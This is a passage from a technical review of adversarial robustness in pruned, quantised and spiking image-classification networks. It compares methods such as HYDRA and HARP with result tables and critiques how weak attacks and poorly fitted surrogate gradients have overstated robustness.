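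However, the proof sketch derives η from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive. For one neuron with 100 inputs, each inactive half of the time, at 50 per cent sparsity, the chance that every input is either inactive or disconnected is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The whole layer is far less likely to be inactive, and if it were, the network would give the same answer to every image, like network D in the first section. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect moderate sparsity to help a working network. Deleting weights can also reduce the output margin, which the bound on the Lipschitz constant does not account for.

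Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, used a similar bound to argue that weights closer to zero make a network more robust. They then pruned adversarially trained networks in a single step, using four rules based on the size of weights, filters or channel scaling factors, and retrained what remained adversarially. The table shows the results of deleting the smallest weights across the whole network. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

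| Test and network | Unpruned | 30% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.8 / 49.4 | 81.9 / 46.6 | 84.7 / 49.6 | 83.9 / 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 78.6 / 44.7 | 80.4 / 44.2 | 80.3 / 43.5 | 79.8 / 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-BC | 76.0 / 44.3 | 74.7 / 43.4 | 73.2 / 42.9 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 41.9 / 14.4 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 42.2 / 17.3 |
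| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 49.5 / 19.7 | 48.2 / 20.5 | 49.0 / 19.9 | 47.0 / 18.7 |

The paper's CIFAR-10 results don't support its conclusion that sparsity improves robustness. Across all four rules, only 4 of the 31 pruned networks beat their unpruned original under attack, and none by more than about half a point. The Tiny-ImageNet results support it better, with 14 of 19 pruned networks beating their original, by up to 2.8 points.

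Reduced overfitting may explain the robustness gains from pruning. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that adversarially trained dense networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones, and that sparsity narrows this gap. A network with fewer connections has less capacity to memorise the training attacks, and this effect may matter more on some datasets than on others.

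In another experiment, Wang, Liao and colleagues copied the weights of a trained sparse VGG-16 back into the full-size network and trained all the connections. A network that started at 95 per cent sparsity reached 47.6 per cent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.7 per cent for the ordinary dense network and 40.1 per cent for a network kept at 95 per cent sparsity. Sparsity helped as a stage in training, but the most robust of the three networks used all its connections.

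### Capacity during training and afterwards

Ye and colleagues scaled the width of a small MNIST network by a factor w. With ordinary training, the narrowest network (w = 1) reached 98.25 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0 per cent under attack. With adversarial training, it scored 11.35 per cent on both. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network probably classified every image as a 1. Adversarial training needed w to be at least 4 to work.

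They then pruned whole filters from the w = 4 network until it was the size of the w = 1 network. The pruned network had 96.22 per cent clean accuracy and 89.41 per cent robust accuracy. A network of that size can therefore be robust, even though adversarial training from random weights failed to make it so. The extra capacity was needed mainly during training.

The method prunes during adversarial training, using an optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps a second, sparse copy of the weights and alternates between two steps. The first trains the full weights on attacked images, with a penalty for differing from the sparse copy. The second rebuilds the sparse copy by keeping the largest weights or filters and setting the rest to zero. The two copies gradually converge, so deleting weights at the end does less damage.

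Pruning can still reduce robustness. Ye and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than ordinary ones, so fewer can be removed safely. According to *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021), they also found that robustness falls as compression increases, but that a pruned large network is still more robust than an unpruned one with a similar number of weights.

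### HYDRA: learning which connections to keep

ADMM still selects connections by size. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead choose the mask that does best on attacked images. Starting from adversarially trained weights W, they look for

m̂ = argmin over m of the average of L_adv(W ⊙ m, x, y), with at most k ones in m

Here m is the pruning mask, ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask value, and L_adv is the loss on images altered by PGD. The weights stay fixed during this search.

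Nobody can try every mask, so HYDRA gives each connection a score s. The score starts in proportion to the weight:

s = √(6/n) · w / max|w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron in the layer and the maximum is over the layer. At each step, the network uses only the connections with the largest absolute scores, but the gradient updates all the scores, so a deleted connection can return. When the search ends, the mask is 1 for connections whose absolute score is above the cut-off for the chosen sparsity, and 0 for the rest. The surviving weights then return to adversarial training from their original values, while the deleted ones stay at zero. The search takes 20 passes through the data and the fine-tuning 100.

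For the four weights from the first section, 0.62, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.41, HYDRA's initial scores are 1.00, −0.08, 0.48 and −0.66, ignoring the constant factor. At 50 per cent sparsity, it therefore starts by keeping 0.62 and −0.41, as magnitude pruning does. If training on the attacked images then changes the last two scores to 0.70 and −0.55, HYDRA keeps 0.30 instead of −0.41.

The next table compares HYDRA with magnitude pruning and with training a compact network from scratch. All the networks are VGG-16 variants trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, and the attack is 50-step PGD with 10 restarts at ε = 8/255. The unpruned network has an accuracy of 82.7 per cent on clean images and 51.9 per cent under attack.

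| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| Smallest weights deleted | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

At 99 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning lowers retained robustness from 0.63 to 0.54, and HYDRA lowers it to 0.57. Robust accuracy therefore falls somewhat further than the drop in clean accuracy would explain, even though both methods retrain on attacked images. At 95 per cent sparsity, HYDRA's retained robustness is 0.62, so most of its drop in robust accuracy comes from a general loss of accuracy.

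The choice of mask can also create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG-16, which had 95.0 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0 per cent under PGD, and searched for the best mask at 50 per cent sparsity without changing the remaining weights. The resulting network kept 43.5 per cent accuracy under attack. The search used attacked images to decide which weights to delete, so it amounted to a form of adversarial training, and the result is not evidence that sparsity itself helps.

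Quantisation did little further damage to these networks. Even at 99 per cent sparsity, rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point each. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* also describes ATMC, a framework that combines pruning, quantisation and adversarial training. ATMC's results indicate a three-way trade-off between accuracy, robustness and size.

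### HARP: a different sparsity for each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of every layer, which is dangerous when some layers are small. The first layer of a VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights, so uniform pruning to 99.9 per cent leaves one or two of them to carry the whole image. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduce, learns how much to remove from each layer as well as which connections to remove. It minimises

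the average of [ max over δ of L(W ⊙ M, x + δ, y) ] + γ · max{ kept/target − 1, 0 }

The first part is the adversarial loss of the pruned network. The second penalises the network for keeping more weights than the target allows, so 15,000 weights against a target of 10,000 gives a penalty of 0.5γ. Each layer has an adjustable number r that sets the share a of its weights to keep:

a = a_min + (1 − a_min)/(1 + e^(−r))

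The minimum a_min is a tenth of the overall share, so HARP never removes an entire layer. HARP starts with a small γ, which favours robustness, and raises γ in steps until the network reaches the target size.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the result with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD, the Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks trained against PGD, with ε = 8/255.

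| Network | Unpruned | Sparsity | ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 99% | 71.4 / 37.6 | 75.5 / 40.9 | 80.1 / 45.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 99.9% | 26.4 / 18.8 | 34.6 / 24.0 | 63.8 / 34.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.7 / 42.1 | 99% | 62.3 / 32.2 | 67.3 / 36.2 | 78.2 / 42.5 |
| VGG-16 | 79.7 / 42.1 | 99.9% | 21.3 / 16.3 | 23.4 / 19.7 | 59.4 / 32.2 |

At 99 per cent sparsity, HARP loses no robust accuracy. At 99.9 per cent, HYDRA's ResNet-18 has higher retained robustness than HARP's (0.69 against 0.54), but only because the HYDRA network's clean accuracy has collapsed.

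The layer rates seem to account for most of HARP's advantage over HYDRA. Zhao and Wressnegger ran HYDRA with layer rates from LAMP, a formula that takes little compute and uses only the sizes of the weights. On the VGG-16 at 99.9 per cent sparsity, this raised HYDRA's clean accuracy from 23.4 to 57.9 per cent and its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 20.6 to 36.0 per cent, close to HARP's 59.1 and 37.4. But HARP with uniform rates also scored far above the original HYDRA, at 50.3 and 34.0 per cent. The two methods are nearly the same in that case, so some other difference in training must have contributed.

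None of these methods preserved robustness on ImageNet. With ε = 4/255, the unpruned ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.3 per cent and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 28.8 per cent. With HARP, these fell to 55.2 and 22.6 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, and to 34.6 and 11.2 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity. Using LAMP's pruning rates made HYDRA worse on ImageNet. The near-lossless result at 99 per cent sparsity therefore applies to small images, much like the clean accuracy of 2-bit SNNs.

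### Retesting the methods with the same attacks

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 methods for producing sparse, robust networks, of which only 9 had been tested with AutoAttack. They retested the methods that had usable code on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the full test sets. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. For the two magnitude-pruning rows, they report only robust accuracy.

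| Method | ResNet-18, unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity | VGG-16, 99% sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude, uniform | not given | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Magnitude, LAMP rates | not given | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 33.1 |
| ADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.6 | 71.2 / 37.2 | 57.7 / 31.3 |
| HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 | 70.6 / 35.6 |
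| HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 | 79.4 / 42.0 |
| Flying Bird | none | 80.7 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 75.4 / 42.0 | 72.5 / 40.5 |
| PwoA | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 | 58.4 / 15.4 |

Flying Bird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, deletes and regrows connections throughout adversarial training, so it has no unpruned original. Flying Bird and HARP, which both adjust the sparsity of each layer, were the only methods to keep more than 40 per cent robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity on both networks. On the ResNet-18 at 99 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP rates did better than five of the ten specialised methods. Piras and colleagues note that few papers had compared their method with such a simple rule.

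The ranking also depends on the perturbation size ε. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust at small ε, Flying Bird was usually the most robust around 8/255, and HYDRA was the most robust at larger ε.

PwoA prunes an adversarially trained network, then trains it to imitate the original without generating new attacked images. At 99 per cent sparsity, a ResNet-18 still had 76 per cent clean accuracy, but its retained robustness had fallen from 0.61 to 0.38.

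HARP's ResNet-18 also lost four points of robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity while gaining clean accuracy, which seems to contradict the lossless result above. The unpruned scores match those of a network that Zhao and Wressnegger trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. In their tests, HARP at 99 per cent sparsity reached about 45.5 per cent under AutoAttack, whether the unpruned network had been trained with TRADES and scored 49.5 per cent or trained against PGD and scored 45.3 per cent. So whether HARP appears to preserve robustness depends partly on how robust the unpruned network was.

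Piras and colleagues found that earlier papers, which relied on PGD, had reported robust accuracy 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than AutoAttack gave at similar sparsities. Flying Bird's ResNet-18, for instance, fell from 51.0 to 46.5 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger's unpruned ResNet-18 and the version pruned with HARP to 99 per cent sparsity both lost 4.8 points when they replaced PGD with AutoAttack, so the lower scores do not mean that pruning caused gradient masking.

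### Deleted connections and firing rates

Pruned SNNs probably also need retraining on attacked images, and pruning too much of a small layer is probably a danger for them too. With direct coding, only the first layer of an SNN receives the pixels, so deleting nearly all of it would be just as harmful as in a conventional network. Designers who need structured pruning for ordinary hardware have more choice than Schmolli and colleagues suggest, since Piras and colleagues count 13 methods that can remove whole filters or channels.

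Firing rates may not respond to pruning the way ReLU activations do. Suppose a LIF neuron with λ = 0.9 and θ = 1 receives an input of 0.30 at every time step. Its potential reaches 1.03 at step 4 and it spikes. If pruning lowers the input to 0.27, the potential reaches only 0.93 at that step. In a network with four time steps, the neuron goes from one spike to none, while a ReLU neuron's output would fall by a tenth. The next layer then receives fewer spikes, so its neurons can stop firing too. Deleting negative weights has the opposite effect and can make neurons fire too often.

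An SNN with lower firing rates could be more robust, or it could only appear so because of gradient masking. Retraining may also restore the original firing rates, so it would help to measure them before and after pruning and to run attacks with several surrogate gradients.

HYDRA and HARP also need gradients to learn their scores. In an SNN, those gradients would pass through both a surrogate for the spikes and the approximation for the mask, so the scores could be less reliable. Learning the mask on an ANN and transferring it to an SNN avoids this (see the section on sparse spiking networks), but the mask reflects the ANN's activations rather than the SNN's firing rates.

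## Discretised inputs and few time steps: the claim of built-in robustness and stronger attacks

Some researchers have argued that SNNs resist adversarial inputs without special training, partly because they reduce an image to a limited number of spikes. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) sets out this argument in detail, but stronger attacks have since weakened it. If coarse signals did make a network robust, the coarse weights of a quantised network might do the same.

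Sharmin and colleagues compared three versions of each network. The first was an ordinary ANN. The second was a converted SNN, which keeps the ANN's weights and sets each layer's firing threshold to the largest input the layer receives, so that the firing rates approximate the ANN's activations. The third was a trained SNN, which started from the converted one and was trained for 15 more epochs with surrogate gradients. All the SNNs used rate coding, with 2,500 time steps for the converted ones and 100 or 200 for the trained ones.

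The table shows accuracy under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The white-box attack used each network's own gradients, and the transferred attack used a separately trained ANN with the same layers.

| Test and network | Version | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | ANN | 90.0% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| | Converted SNN | 89.9% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| | Trained SNN | 89.3% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
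| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ANN | 88.0% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| | Converted SNN | 87.5% | 1.4% | 41.6% |
| | Trained SNN | 86.1% | 4.9% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | ANN | 67.1% | 8.5% | 15.6% |
| | Converted SNN | 66.8% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| | Trained SNN | 64.4% | 6.3% | 16.5% |

Under the white-box attack, the trained SNNs scored two or three points higher on CIFAR-10, but every network's accuracy fell below 5 per cent. The ANN did better on CIFAR-100. The claim of built-in robustness therefore rests on the transferred attack, which Sharmin and colleagues prefer because it tests all three versions on identical images. But the attack tailors those images to the ANN used to generate them, so a network can score well simply by responding differently from that ANN. The converted SNNs, which imitate an ANN, scored almost exactly the same as one.

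The largest advantage, 6.7 points on the VGG-5, is also inconsistent across the paper's results. In a second comparison of VGG-5 networks, the trained SNN scored 9.7 per cent under PGD transferred from an ANN, and the converted SNN scored 11.6 per cent. The FGSM results in the two comparisons are almost identical, and the paper doesn't explain why the PGD results differ.

### Fewer time steps and coarser pixels

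To find the source of the robustness, Sharmin and colleagues rounded CIFAR-10 pixels to 4 or 2 bits before rate coding, and varied the number of time steps. They attacked the SNN with FGSM examples transferred from an ANN. With 4-bit pixels, training the SNN with 50 time steps instead of 150 raised robust accuracy by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9 to 87.5 per cent. Two-bit pixels raised robust accuracy further.

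The converted SNN's robust accuracy rose from about 21 to 28 per cent when the pixels were rounded to 2 bits instead of 4, but hardly changed between 300 and 2,000 time steps. Sharmin and colleagues explain that over so many time steps the spike train averages out, and the network receives nearly the same rounded pixel value as an ANN would.

They attribute the trained SNN's gain to the coarseness of short spike trains, but this is probably not the main cause. A pixel has 51 possible spike counts over 50 time steps, so neighbouring values are about 5 brightness levels apart. This spacing is finer than the 8 levels by which the attacker can change a pixel, so it can't remove much of the attack. The random noise in rate coding is larger. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation of the firing rate over T time steps is √(0.25/T), or 18 brightness levels at 50 time steps, 10 at 150 and 3 at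 2,000. Noise would explain both the gain in the trained SNN and its absence in the converted one.

The difference matters because an attacker can average noise away by encoding the same image several times. Recent SNNs that use direct coding have no input noise, so the experiment is no evidence that reducing their time steps from eight to four would make them robust.

### Why coarse weights are different

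Rounding an input can erase an attacker's change to it, but rounding a weight only alters how much that change affects the neuron's input sum. The example neuron from the section on single neurons has weights of 0.62, −0.35 and 0.20 and receives pixels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift its input sum by up to 0.037. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this shift to 0.031, but every pixel change still affects the sum.

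Two-bit pixels can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the rounding boundaries are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The first and third pixels both round to 2/3, and a change of 8/255 moves neither across a boundary. The second pixel is exactly on a boundary, so the slightest change moves its rounded value by 1/3 and shifts the sum by 0.117, three times as much as without rounding. If that pixel had been 0.45, the attacker could not have changed the sum at all.

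Coarser rounding changes fewer pixels but changes each one by more, and over a whole image these two effects tend to cancel. Permitted values are 17 brightness levels apart at 4 bits and 85 apart at 2 bits. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 levels moves 47 per cent of 4-bit pixels across a rounding boundary but only 9 per cent of 2-bit pixels. Each of those pixels moves by a full step, so the average change across the image is still 8 levels, as with the rounded activations in *Defensive Quantization*. Coarse rounding protects the network only if most pixels lie far from a boundary, or if the attacker's gradient comes from a network that handles the rounded pixels differently.

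Weight rounding offers neither kind of protection, because it happens before the attack begins and an attacker with a copy of the network has the rounded weights. The results for coarse inputs therefore don't predict how robust a network with 4-bit or 2-bit weights will be.

### An attack through firing rates

Sharmin and colleagues found a second source of robustness in the neurons' leak. Lowering the leak factor λ to 0.95 raised accuracy under transferred attacks by 3 to 6 points and changed clean accuracy by no more than about 2 points. A neuron with a lower λ leaks more and spikes less. If each time step adds a tenth of the threshold to the membrane potential, a neuron with λ = 0.99 first spikes at step 11 and one with λ = 0.95 at step 14, while one with λ = 0.9 never quite reaches the threshold. Sharmin and colleagues argue that sparser spikes pass on less of the attack.

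In 2023, Bu, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* with an attack designed for SNNs. They first shuffled each neuron's spikes in time, which keeps the spike count but destroys the timing. Accuracy changed by less than one point for a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.6 points for a network on DVS-CIFAR10. These networks evidently use firing rates and almost no timing, so an attacker can ignore the timing too.

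The standard white-box attack sends the gradient back through every neuron at every time step, and errors from the surrogate multiply across both layers and time. The rate attack treats each neuron as a function that turns an average input I into a firing rate r, so the gradient passes through each layer only once. For a neuron without leak, the slope it uses is

∂r/∂I = 1/(βθ) if 0 ≤ I ≤ βθ, otherwise 0

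The paper sets θ = 1 and β = 2, which gives a slope of 0.5 for average inputs between 0 and 2. The true curve is flat above the threshold, but inputs in a real network vary over time, so a neuron's firing rate can still change with its input there. For leaky neurons, the attack uses a shallower slope where the input is too weak to cause a spike on its own.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a directly coded VGG-11 with eight time steps under FGSM at ε = 8/255, calculated from the success rates that Bu and colleagues report.

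| Leak factor λ | Clean | Standard surrogate | Rate gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (no leak) | 93.1% | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 93.0% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The network without leak appears the most robust with the standard surrogate, the opposite of the earlier finding, but the three networks are almost equally robust with the rate gradient. Most of the difference between them came from how well the standard surrogate suited each one. A study of bit widths could also mistake this effect for a difference in robustness.

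Bu and colleagues conclude that SNNs of LIF neurons are no more robust than a quantised ANN with the same architecture. The choice of gradient mattered less under five-step PGD, which reduced the accuracy of every directly coded CIFAR-10 network to less than 1 per cent with either gradient.

Rate-coded networks were harder to attack. With 16 time steps, a VGG-11 kept 39.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM with the standard surrogate and 36.4 per cent with the rate gradient. Under PGD it kept 41.7 and 37.2 per cent respectively. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, so the random coding was probably disrupting it. Doubling the time steps while computing the attack gives a better estimate of the firing rates, and lowered accuracy under rate-gradient FGSM to 34.2 per cent.

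### Fitting the surrogate to the network

A poor surrogate can badly distort a comparison, as results for adversarially trained SNNs show. *Attacking the Spike* tested four training methods with Auto-PGD at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The table gives the attack's success rate on correctly classified images with the least and most effective of seven surrogates.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: least effective | Most effective | CIFAR-100: least effective | Most effective |
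| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, with images from a diffusion model | 34.1% | 56.0% | 44.8% | 64.3% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 54.6% | 73.2% | 82.2% | 90.6% |
| HIRE | 31.3% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 95.9% |
| Temporal information concentration | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

HIRE trains an SNN with crafted input noise. It looks like the best of the four defences when the attack uses the least effective surrogate gradient, but an attack with the most effective one fools the network on nearly every image. An arctangent-shaped surrogate usually worked best on the two CIFAR datasets and a piecewise exponential one on ImageNet, so a surrogate chosen on one task may fail on another.

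One remedy is the ensemble of surrogates that Özdenizci and Legenstein used. One of their networks kept 26.51 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with the rate gradient, but only 19.65 per cent under the ensemble.

An ensemble still applies the same curve to every neuron. The adaptive surrogate of Wang, Zhao and colleagues gives each neuron its own curve for every time step and image. They measure how much of the gradient a curve loses at a distance x from the threshold by

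G(x) = the area under the surrogate curve between −x and x

The total area is 1, so G runs from 0, where no gradient is lost, to 1, where it has vanished. G approaches 1 sooner for a narrow curve, so the attack chooses the narrowest, and therefore most accurate, curve that keeps the average loss at or below a limit A. For the arctangent surrogate, the required sharpness α is

α = 2·tan(πA/2) / (π·m)

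where m is the neuron's average distance from its threshold. With A = 0.87, a neuron that is typically 0.5 from its threshold gets α = 6, and one that is typically 0.05 away gets α = 61. Since the attack changes the image, m changes too, so the attack updates it as a running average at each step. In practice it also adds a margin for the variation in the distance, which makes the curves slightly wider.

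Even with better gradients, PGD and Auto-PGD failed to converge on robust SNNs after hundreds of steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore designed SA-PGD, an optimiser that averages recent gradients to smooth out errors, takes smaller steps on pixels whose gradients have been large, and limits how much any pixel can change in one step.

The table gives the success rates of 100-step attacks at ε = 8/255 on SNNs adversarially trained with five-step PGD.

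| Test and network | Standard surrogate, Auto-PGD | Rate gradient, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, SA-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 72.4% | 67.2% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-19 | 75.4% | 63.9% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-43 | 72.8% | 59.3% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-9 | 84.3% | 82.2% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-19 | 88.2% | 82.5% | 91.6% | 93.2% |

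The ResNet-19 had 78.7 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, as those of Bu and colleagues do, its robust accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.1 per cent between the first and last columns. This drop supports the paper's claim that the robustness of current SNNs has been "significantly overestimated".

The ranking of the networks also changes, as the ResNet-43 appears slightly more robust than the ResNet-19 with the standard surrogate but is less robust with the adaptive one. The rate gradient, which beat the standard surrogate on ordinary networks, does worse here on all five. Replacing Auto-PGD with SA-PGD barely helped with the standard surrogate (75.1 per cent instead of 75.4 on the ResNet-19), so the better optimiser was of little use without better gradients.

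Adversarially trained networks keep some robustness against the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 79.6 per cent of images for a ResNet-19 trained with TRADES and on 77.0 per cent when adversarial training included a penalty that makes gradients sparser. These figures could still rise, since Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the loss under the adaptive attack only began to level off at about 1,000 steps.

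### Random rounding as a defence

Coarse inputs have recently returned as a deliberate defence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, round each pixel at random to one of its two nearest permitted values, with a new draw at every time step. For a pixel x and a scale N, the network receives

⌈xN⌉/N with probability xN − ⌊xN⌋, otherwise ⌊xN⌋/N

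where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With N = 2, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.8. With N = 1, the method is the same as rate coding. With N = 255, ordinary image pixels need no rounding, and the method is direct coding. The variance at each time step is at most 1/(4N²), so N controls the noise.

If an attacker raises the pixel of 0.8 by 8/255, the probability that the network receives 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.66, so in most time steps it receives the same value as before. But the average input still rises by the full 8/255, because the rounding is unbiased. The method adds noise without removing any of the attack, so a network's measured robustness depends on whether the attacker averages over the noise.

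The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WRN-16 with eight time steps, N = 2 and ε = 8/255. Both attacks ran for 10 steps. Regularised adversarial training and TGO (the threshold penalty with noisy neurons) are the same methods as in the section on single neurons.

| Training | Direct coding: clean | PGD | Auto-PGD | Random rounding: clean | PGD | Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
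| Adversarial | 91.2% | 18.6% | 16.0% | 89.0% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Regularised adversarial | 92.1% | 20.5% | 19.3% | 88.9% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Sparse-gradient penalty | 92.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 85.6% | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| TGO | 89.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 83.2% | 28.6% | 39.9% |

Random rounding improved robust accuracy in every row and lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 7 points. With ordinary training, it raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 9.2 per cent. Longer attacks reduced the gains, but with regularised adversarial training the network had 26.6 per cent accuracy after 50 steps of PGD, about twice the 13.1 per cent with direct coding.

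Liu and colleagues tested each network with several surrogates and with both standard and rate gradients, and reported the strongest attack, which is better than using the training surrogate alone. But they do not mention averaging the gradient over several random encodings of the same image. Wang, Zhao and colleagues do this when they attack rate-coded networks, using 10 encodings per step. Each gradient in Liu and colleagues' attacks combines eight random draws, one per time step, but for the pixel of 0.8 this still leaves a standard deviation of about 22 brightness levels.

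The Auto-PGD results suggest that the noise interferes with the attack. Auto-PGD is at least as strong as PGD in all four rows with direct coding, but 9 to 15 points weaker with random rounding. It adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is rising, and random changes in the loss could easily disrupt that adjustment. The gains may be partly real, but an attack that averages over the random encoding would probably reduce them.

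The direct-coding results also provide a check on earlier defences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-16 with TGO alone, and it kept 51.40 per cent accuracy under FGSM. The version trained by Liu and colleagues kept 0.2 per cent under a one-step attack with a small random start. Their network used eight time steps instead of four, which may account for some of the difference, but the wider choice of surrogates is a likely cause.

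### A detector that seemed to fail differently

A weak attack can also mislead researchers about how a network fails. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects in a photograph. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both the labels and the positions of the boxes. They used PGD to try to lower the detectors' total confidence, which should make boxes disappear.

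Three of the detectors lost most of their boxes. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71 per cent of them under 10 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, but its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A monitor that only counted boxes would have seen a fairly healthy detector. Kang and Baek measure the mismatch with an index:

index = percentage of mAP lost − percentage of detections lost

For EMS-YOLO the index is 92.0 − 29.0 = +63.0. A value near zero means accuracy and the number of boxes fall together. The index was −3.7 for a conventional detector related to EMS-YOLO, and at most +5.5 for the other spiking detectors. Kang and Baek infer that how a network fails can depend on the kind of computation it performs, and note that EMS-YOLO was the only one of the four that met all their conditions for neuromorphic hardware.

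The mismatch nearly disappeared under stronger attacks. The index fell to +5.6 after 100 steps of PGD and to +0.4 after 100 steps of Auto-PGD, which removed 89.0 per cent of the boxes and 89.4 per cent of the mAP. The simplest explanation is that the short attack had not run for enough steps.

The results at different perturbation limits support this explanation. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4 per cent of the boxes at ε = 2/255, 72.2 per cent at 4/255 and only 29.0 per cent at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attack that worked properly would have removed at least as many boxes at the higher limit. The step size was a quarter of ε, and the larger steps may have overshot.

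Kang and Baek reject gradient masking for three reasons. Images made on other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO, and longer attacks removed more boxes. Adding a term to PGD that disturbs the membrane potentials also raised the share of mAP lost by 2.4 points on EMS-YOLO, but changed it by at most half a point on the other spiking detectors. The weak transfer rules out only one symptom of masking, longer attacks would also remove more boxes if the short attack had stopped too early, and the 2.4-point increase is small. EMS-YOLO is not robust at this ε, because its mAP collapsed under every version of the attack, but the apparent difference in how it failed depended on which version was used.

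They also compressed the conventional detector to 8 and 4 bits and pruned it by up to 70 per cent, and the index stayed below zero. They did not report the same test on a compressed EMS-YOLO.

### Comparing bit widths fairly

To compare an SNN at 8, 4 and 2 bits, a researcher should create the adversarial images separately on each compressed network. If every version is tested on the same images, made on the full-precision original, the 2-bit version could score well just because it differs most from the original. Transferred images are still worth testing as an extra attack, since they may be all a real attacker has.

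Each version also needs its own surrogate. The comparisons of leak factors, training methods and network depths all changed with the surrogate, and bit width can affect the surrogate's fit even more directly. Suppose a chip stores 4-bit weights as whole numbers from −7 to 7 and 8-bit weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127. A threshold of 1 then becomes 7 in the first network and 127 in the second. If a researcher attacks both with the same surrogate curve, it is 18 times narrower relative to the threshold in the 8-bit network. Far fewer neurons will contribute to that network's gradient, and the network may look more robust for that reason alone. The adaptive surrogate avoids this because it scales the curve to each neuron's distance from its threshold. The search for the best settings should be equally thorough at every bit width.

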